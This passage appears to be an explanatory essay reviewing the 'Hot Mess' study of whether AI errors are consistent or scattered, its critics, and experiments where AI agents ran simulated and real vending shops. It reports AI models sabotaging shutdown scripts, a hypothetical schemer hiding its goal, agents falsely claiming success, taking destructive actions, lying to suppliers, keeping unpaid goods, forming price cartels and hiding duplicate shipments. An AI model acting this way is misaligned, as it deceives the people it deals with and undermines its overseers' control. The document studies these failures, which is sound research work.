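Its error-incoherence is therefore 2/3. A model that always chooses B has an error of 2, which is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0 even though it is wrong twice as often.

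The paper's main results use a version of the measure based on logarithms of probabilities. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with the squared-error version, but the difference between the two versions matters later.

### Thirty attempts at each question

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a model family that comes in several sizes. All of them write out their reasoning before answering. The models answered difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. They also tried to repair real software (SWE-bench), and automatic checks tested whether the repairs worked.

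Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each set three times, so the variance there reflects both the change of examples and chance. On SWE-bench, they recorded which checks each attempt passed.

They also asked the safety questions without answer options. Bias has no clear meaning there, so they measured only variance, using a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. In the version with options, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. The researchers chose that example because its variance was among the highest in the data.

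### Longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors

When Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the model took. It rose for all the models and types of task they measured, but much more steeply for some models than for others.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty is an obvious explanation for the result. One reader, commenting on a critique of the paper, called it trivial, since a harder task causes more slips but gives a model no new reason to pursue an unwanted goal. Slips therefore make up a larger share of the error.

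The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. On SWE-bench, splitting the attempts by number of actions gave a similar result.

So the difficulty of the question isn't the whole explanation, but that doesn't mean long reasoning causes the scatter. A model may write more because its answer is already unstable. On some questions, a short argument could plausibly support only one answer, while a long argument could support several. Larger reasoning budgets, which let a model reason more, also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused the scatter, one would expect larger budgets to increase it.

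The cause may not matter much to someone using a model. When a model reasons for unusually long about a question, it is worth asking again to see whether the answer changes.

### Larger models and a toy optimiser

The results for model size were less uniform. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster than variance. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

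Results on the easy questions may be misleading, because the calculation assumes that every official answer is correct. If a few are wrong, a good model will disagree with them every time, and this will be counted as bias. As a model learns the rest of the easy material, these questions make up more of its remaining error, which would make its errors look more consistent.

The team also trained small neural networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical valley. The valley had four dimensions and curved about 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, making it hard to descend. Each network received its position as a string of digits and produced its next step in the same form. The smallest network had about 47,000 adjustable numbers and the largest about 5 million. After training, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096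 starting points, relying on its own predictions.

Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Their finishing points centred more closely on the lowest point but were still scattered around it. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

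That reading is open to question. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique by RobertM, a member of the forum LessWrong, points out that the small networks missed the target because they were incapable, not because they had a different goal. The researchers had also made the networks' outputs deterministic, so the scatter came from starting in different places. This is different from the variance in a language model's answers when it is asked the same question 30 times.

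Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends in toy systems often continue up to intelligent models. That has been true of the overall error in predicting text, but it is less clear that trends in the ratio between two parts of the error will also continue.

### Averaging repeated answers

Scattered errors are easier to fix than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging a group of E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as expected from theory. In the four-option example, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 2/3 to 1/15 while bias² stayed at 1/3, so the error would fall from 1 to 0.4 and error-incoherence from 2/3 to 1/6. Poddar and colleagues' majority votes on syllogisms worked for the same reason.

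But an agent can't average an email it has already sent with nine others it might have sent. When actions are irreversible, errors can also build up from one step to the next unless something corrects them.

### When a better model looks more incoherent

RobertM mainly objects that error-incoherence ignores the amount of error. A model that is right 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of three wrong options at random scores about 0.99 on the squared-error version, which makes it look like an extreme "hot mess", while a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0.

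Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken program but replies that the ratio is meant to describe what errors look like, regardless of how many there are. In his view, scattered errors would still be good news, because any unwanted goal the model pursued would vary over time and between copies of the model.

As a defence of the definition, this is fair. But the ratio doesn't separate the type of error from the amount as cleanly as he implies. Suppose a model is right with probability p and otherwise always chooses the same wrong option. Its mistakes could hardly be more alike. Its error is 2(1 − p) and its bias² is 2(1 − p)², so bias makes up a share 1 − p of the error, and

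error-incoherence = 1 − (1 − p) = p

The model's error-incoherence equals its accuracy. If its accuracy improves from 60% to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even though it still makes exactly the same mistake when it is wrong.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found that this problem is worse in the logarithmic version. Whenever a model's most common answer is correct, that version counts nearly all of the model's error as variance, however rarely the model is wrong. They demonstrated this with made-up sets of nine answers to a question with three options. The last column of the table gives the squared-error score for the same answers.

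| Correct answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Logarithmic version | Squared-error version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.500 |

On either version, a model that is right eight times out of nine scores as more incoherent than one that spreads its answers evenly over the options.

Over a whole test, the logarithmic score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models take a ten-question test, attempting each question 30 times. The smaller model gives the same wrong answer to four questions every time and gets each of the other six right 24 times. It departs from its usual answer 36 times and is wrong 156 times, so it scores about 0.23. The larger model always gets the first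 four questions right and gets each of the other six right 27 times. It departs from its usual answer only 18 times, but those are also its only mistakes, so it scores 1.

Graham and colleagues then reanalyzed the original data on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 using four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest, but error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models.

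The larger models in these families changed their answers less often, so they were not messier in any ordinary sense. A larger share of their remaining mistakes were occasional lapses, which averaging can fix.

The finding about long reasoning is less vulnerable to this criticism, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and lower accuracy alone would tend to reduce error-incoherence. Graham and colleagues re-examined the trend with model size but not the trend with reasoning length.

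### How often recent models contradict themselves

A model can vary its answers without being confused. It may read an ambiguous question in two reasonable ways, or it may have no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues mention an experiment in which models often sabotaged a shutdown script instead of letting it interrupt their work, which looked like an urge to survive. Other researchers later found that most of the resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

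To rule out such explanations as far as possible, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obvious best answer. One was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to each model 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups.

The 16 standard OpenAI and Anthropic models, which included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Each took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. This is encouraging, but the questions were much easier than GPQA's, and companies train their models to answer many of them in a particular way. Graham and colleagues say that a good score doesn't guarantee that a model is coherent.

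Contradictions were far more common in models that researchers had deliberately trained on a narrow set of examples. One of these, trained to write insecure computer code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked 20 times who it was. When asked whether it had goals its developers hadn't intended, it claimed in one answer to want maximum power and in another to want to make the world a better place. It had also become worse at arithmetic, so some of the confusion may be due to general damage.

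Researchers use such models as stand-ins for an AI with a stable bad goal, but this one doesn't seem to have one. Consistency also depended heavily on the training data. Two models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics became about as consistent as the original model when their training data also included an equal number of harmless examples. So it would be a mistake to assume that incoherence simply comes with intelligence.

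### What scattered errors imply about a superintelligence

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. In their example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

RobertM thinks the experiments don't support any such conclusion about superintelligence. His most important example is a deceptive schemer, an AI that hides an unwanted goal until it can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer's failures would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about something its makers didn't want. That is true once the schemer acts on its goal, but an experiment can only count the errors a model makes during the experiment. A schemer could try its best on science questions, make a few scattered errors, and score as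 a harmless hot mess.

The paper also argues, more abstractly, that only a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that change over time according to rules act as optimisers, so a language model is unlikely to become one without a lot of effort. RobertM answers that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and training produces those. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says his point is that every useful property takes work. But AI companies are working hard to make agents that complete long tasks, so the argument gives little reason to expect the companies to fail.

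Another commenter, David Johnston, gives a better defence of the paper. He argues that a skilled planner with the wrong goal would usually know which action served that goal best, so it would tend to fail in the same way each time. He mentions a game-playing program that learned to move right instead of fetching a coin. Scattered errors in very capable models would therefore be some evidence that they were not skilled planners with wrong goals. Even so, Johnston considers the paper's results extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

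In the discussion below *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. A more precise name for what they had measured would be "cross-sample error-consistency". They had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together.

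That last gap is serious. An agent might pick a harmful goal at random at the start of each job and pursue it skilfully for a week. Its error-incoherence would be high because its failures would vary greatly from job to job, but nobody who watched it for that week would call it a hot mess. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the related complaint that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

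Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post that accompanied the paper, calling it hasty and in places "sloppy", but he rejected RobertM's criticism of the paper itself. The revised post says that intelligence and error-incoherence have an "inconsistent relationship". The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, whereas the revised version says that their failures become more incoherent. Both versions predict industrial accidents and say that the consistent pursuit of an unwanted goal is less likely.

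### Badly specified goals and newer models

That prediction doesn't cover models trained towards the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between what a model does and what its training rewards, and another between what its training rewards and what people wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tests, where the target was the right answer or a working repair. As models get better at what their training rewards, variance and the first gap should shrink, but that improvement alone won't shrink the second. They worry that the second gap would come to make up most of the error.

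In that case, a very capable model trained on a bad measure would fail consistently. The nanny with the jars is an extreme example, and reward hacking may be a milder one. The hot mess theory therefore does little to reduce concern about badly chosen goals, and Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on such goals has become relatively more important.

The team did its research in the summer of 2025, mostly on models released earlier that year. This is a limitation because the length of task that agents complete unsupervised doubles roughly twice a year, according to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). Graham and colleagues tested newer models, but with different questions and a different measure. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment on newer models.

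Studies of agents on long tasks come closest to measuring whether AI failures are consistent or random. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) examined more than 3,100 attempts and found that the mix of failures changed as tasks became longer. Planning mistakes and forgetting were the main problems, and early mistakes affected later actions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that some agents repeatedly claimed successes they had not achieved, and that some attempts counted as solved included irreversible, destructive actions.

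Neither study separates bias from variance, and a recurring type of failure can reflect either one. An agent that tends to forget instructions may forget a different one on each attempt and get different results, which is variance. If an agent claims success every time it fails, the error is a bias that averaging its reports would not correct.

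## AI agents running a shop: irrational conduct over long tasks

Running a vending machine requires no difficult reasoning. The owner orders snacks and drinks, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the money. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, chose this simple job for *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether a model that can manage each step can keep doing so for months. Anthropic then let a model run a real shop in its office. In both experiments, the agent had to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

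### A simulated vending machine

In Vending-Bench, an agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email, and another model writes the wholesalers' replies. A second agent acts as an on-site worker, filling the vending machine and collecting cash on request. Simulated customers buy less when prices are high and more at weekends. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

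A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but the agent could see only the latest 30,000. It could save notes and look them up later.

The score is the agent's final cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Backlund and Petersson planned five runs for each of nine models. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did it once, in five hours. The table gives some of the results.

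| | Average score | Worst run | Average share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Sonnet's average was far above the person's score, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Four of the nine models ended with less than their starting $500 on average. The comparison with people is rough because we can't tell from one attempt how much people's results vary. The person also got through only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini lasted 222. Backlund and Petersson still expect people to be more reliable, and the participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they tried.

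### Misreading a delivery date

Most of the breakdowns began the same way. A supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and asked the second agent to load them. The goods were due later that day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

In its shortest run, Sonnet treated the error as a failure of the whole system. It also misread the rules to mean that it would lose after ten days without sales. It emailed executives who did not exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, Sonnet wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. When prompted to carry on, it repeatedly answered that the business was dead. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

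Other models failed less dramatically. In one run, o3-mini wrote that it was advancing to the next day but didn't use the tool for doing so, and it made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro described itself as down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent the supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

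### Claude's office shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal, the cubes became popular, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what it would have to pay for them. The shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and sold them for less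 than it had paid.

Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, including a 25% discount for Anthropic employees. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When an employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning, it promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius sent several emails to Anthropic's security team.

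It then worked out that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which security staff told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to selling snacks. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended.

### Later phases and newer models

The second phase went better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), the company moved Claudius to newer models, Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and money-losing weeks largely disappeared.

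Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so some of the generosity continued in other forms. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", until stronger prompts stopped them.

People could still easily talk the agents into bad decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing onion prices months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Claudius offered an employee a security guard job at less than California's minimum wage. It also announced that someone called Mihir was the new chief executive, based on one employee's unsupported account of a vote. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* did more damage when they tried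 a version of the shop in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent there ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of the company's original simulation. A run covers a full year, suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries come late, and customers demand refunds, but agents get better tools for notes and reminders. The highest-scoring models use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the original test every model used its tools less as time went on and, on average, eventually stopped selling.

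GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, $15,515, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. These figures aren't comparable with the 2025 scores because the rules have changed. But Grok 4.3 ended the same simulated year with an average of $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537, so the tools alone don't explain the improvement. The improvement is also uneven, since Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5.

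Even the best agents seem to be mediocre at running a shop. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's average, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That figure is a calculation, and a person might find it hard to reach.

Real businesses remain difficult for AI agents too. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent and run their own online companies. Eight of the listed companies had made 11 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. New companies often lose money at first, so this is only weak evidence that the agents run them badly. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop with two human employees that Andon Labs has handed to a Claude-based agent called Luna.

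Agents now abandon a healthy business or sell below cost much less often. They also seem to mistake themselves for humans less often. Futurism quotes the Cambridge ethicist Henry Shevlin as saying that models often didn't realise they were AI, but now have a good grasp of their situation. It has proved harder to stop agents from giving in to persuasive customers.

### False beliefs that later text builds on

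*AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of vending agents, points out that a final bank balance doesn't explain why an agent broke down. Finding the cause requires reading what the agent wrote during the run, and those records suggest several explanations.

Once Sonnet had declared the business closed, the declaration became part of the text from which it chose each further action. If the business had closed, the $2 charges would have been improper, and complaining to the authorities would have made some sense. Sonnet's inferences were therefore not especially bad, but, as with the golden toasters, it should have given up a premise, because the charges themselves were evidence that the business was still open.

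Gemini 2.0 Flash's recovery supports this explanation. It had declared its business a failure and written hundreds of messages complaining and telling stories about itself. In one story, the agent checked its inbox again and noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. Gemini then restocked the machine and made some sales. Claudius also recovered after its beliefs changed, although its new belief was also false.

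These records show the order of events, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. A better test would be to restart a failing run with the false statement deleted and check whether the agent does better. Backlund and Petersson do not report trying this.

### Whether the agents ran out of memory

Perhaps the agents broke down because the task was too long for their memory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes three things that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether the system keeps information for later. In Vending-Bench, the task was long, but the agents could see only a short stretch of text at once and were supposed to rely on notes for the rest.

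Running out of context could do harm in two ways. The first is that a model gets worse as its input grows. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the software limited the input to 30,000 tokens and the models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million. The input also stopped growing once it reached the limit, yet Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days on average.

Backlund and Petersson also compared the day each model's visible memory filled up with the day it stopped selling. The correlation across the nine models was only 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. They conclude that growing input cannot be the whole explanation. But without one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is about 0.8. That model's average and worst results are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run.

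The higher figure wouldn't prove that full memory causes breakdowns either. An agent that does more each day takes fewer days both to fill its memory and to reach the limit of 2,000 messages, so its pace alone could produce the correlation.

The second possibility is that the agent forgets something important when old text drops out of view. Consistent with this, seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled, but Haiku stopped on about day 8, more than three weeks before its memory was full. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 60,000 tokens, it did worse than with 10,000. More memory should have helped if forgetting were the main problem, although five runs of one weak model aren't enough to settle this.

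Agents can also keep notes without using them. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never reread one. Anthropic describes memory as a substantial challenge in the first phase of its project, and forgetting might explain why Claudius brought back the discounts it had just abolished. The best models now get through a year of 3,000 to 6,000 messages without their performance declining, so a task much longer than an agent's visible memory need not end in a breakdown. Better notes may partly explain this improvement.

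### Training to please

Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its bad deals because its training as a helpful assistant left it too accommodating. The pattern of errors supports this, since Claudius's mistakes mostly favoured whoever was asking. If they had been random, it would have overcharged customers about as often as it undercharged them, so much of its error was bias in the sense used in the previous section.

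Seymour Cash, the manager, whose job included refusing unwise requests, approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, the shopkeeper, so a shared habit from training would also explain why Cash was little stricter than Claudius. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer, a fixed procedure that does not depend on the agent's willingness to say no.

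However, Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the prompts and the management over the same months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Training to please explains the discounts well, but it doesn't fit some other failures. An assistant that was too eager to please would have rushed to buy the Scottish soft drink, and the meltdowns, such as Haiku's threats to its supplier, are also hard to explain this way.

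### Robots that cannot settle on a route

Much simpler machines can get stuck as well. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) simulates a robot that looks for food on a small grid with walls. In one case, two routes are equally good, and a long-range planner may choose one while a short-range planner chooses the other. If the robot replans at every step and nothing commits it to either route, it can keep switching direction even though its surroundings haven't changed.

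Another of Howard's examples uses a "fear" score, a number that records bad experiences in each square. The robot always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest score. Suppose it stands on a square that scores 0.1, and the squares around it score 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. It moves to the 0.3 square. That square's other neighbours score 0.4, so the robot goes back to the 0.1 square and repeats the two moves forever.

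Each move follows the rule exactly, but the robot never reaches any food. The designer can fix this with a small change to the rule: a penalty of more than 0.3 for undoing the last move, which makes the squares with 0.4 more attractive than going back. For the two equal routes, the designer can have the robot switch only when the new route is better by a clear margin.

Howard calls such patterns neuroses and compares them to human anxiety, but a faulty numerical rule is enough to explain them. Howard built these grids to produce the loops, so they show that a certain kind of planner can oscillate, but not how often real robots do. They also don't explain Claudius's behavior, because Claudius didn't have two route planners or a fear score.

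### Failing through persistence

Some newer AI shopkeepers misbehave in ways that make money. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for each soda and soon after told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for.

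Unlike Sonnet's letter to the FBI, which served no purpose, these lies serve the goal the agents were given, which is to maximise their bank balance. They will be judged on nothing else. If the lies work and nobody punishes them, they are instrumentally rational, like reward hacking. But agents can succeed without lying, since Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra doing so and it has the highest score. Other misconduct has declined. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games against other agents, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

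METR's August 2026 investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face found that many agents had kept pursuing a shared, unauthorised goal. Agents can therefore fail at long tasks by persisting in the wrong goal as well as by becoming confused, and fixing one problem may worsen the other. For example, good notes help an agent keep a shop running for a year, but Grok 4.7 used its notes to make hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers a standing policy.
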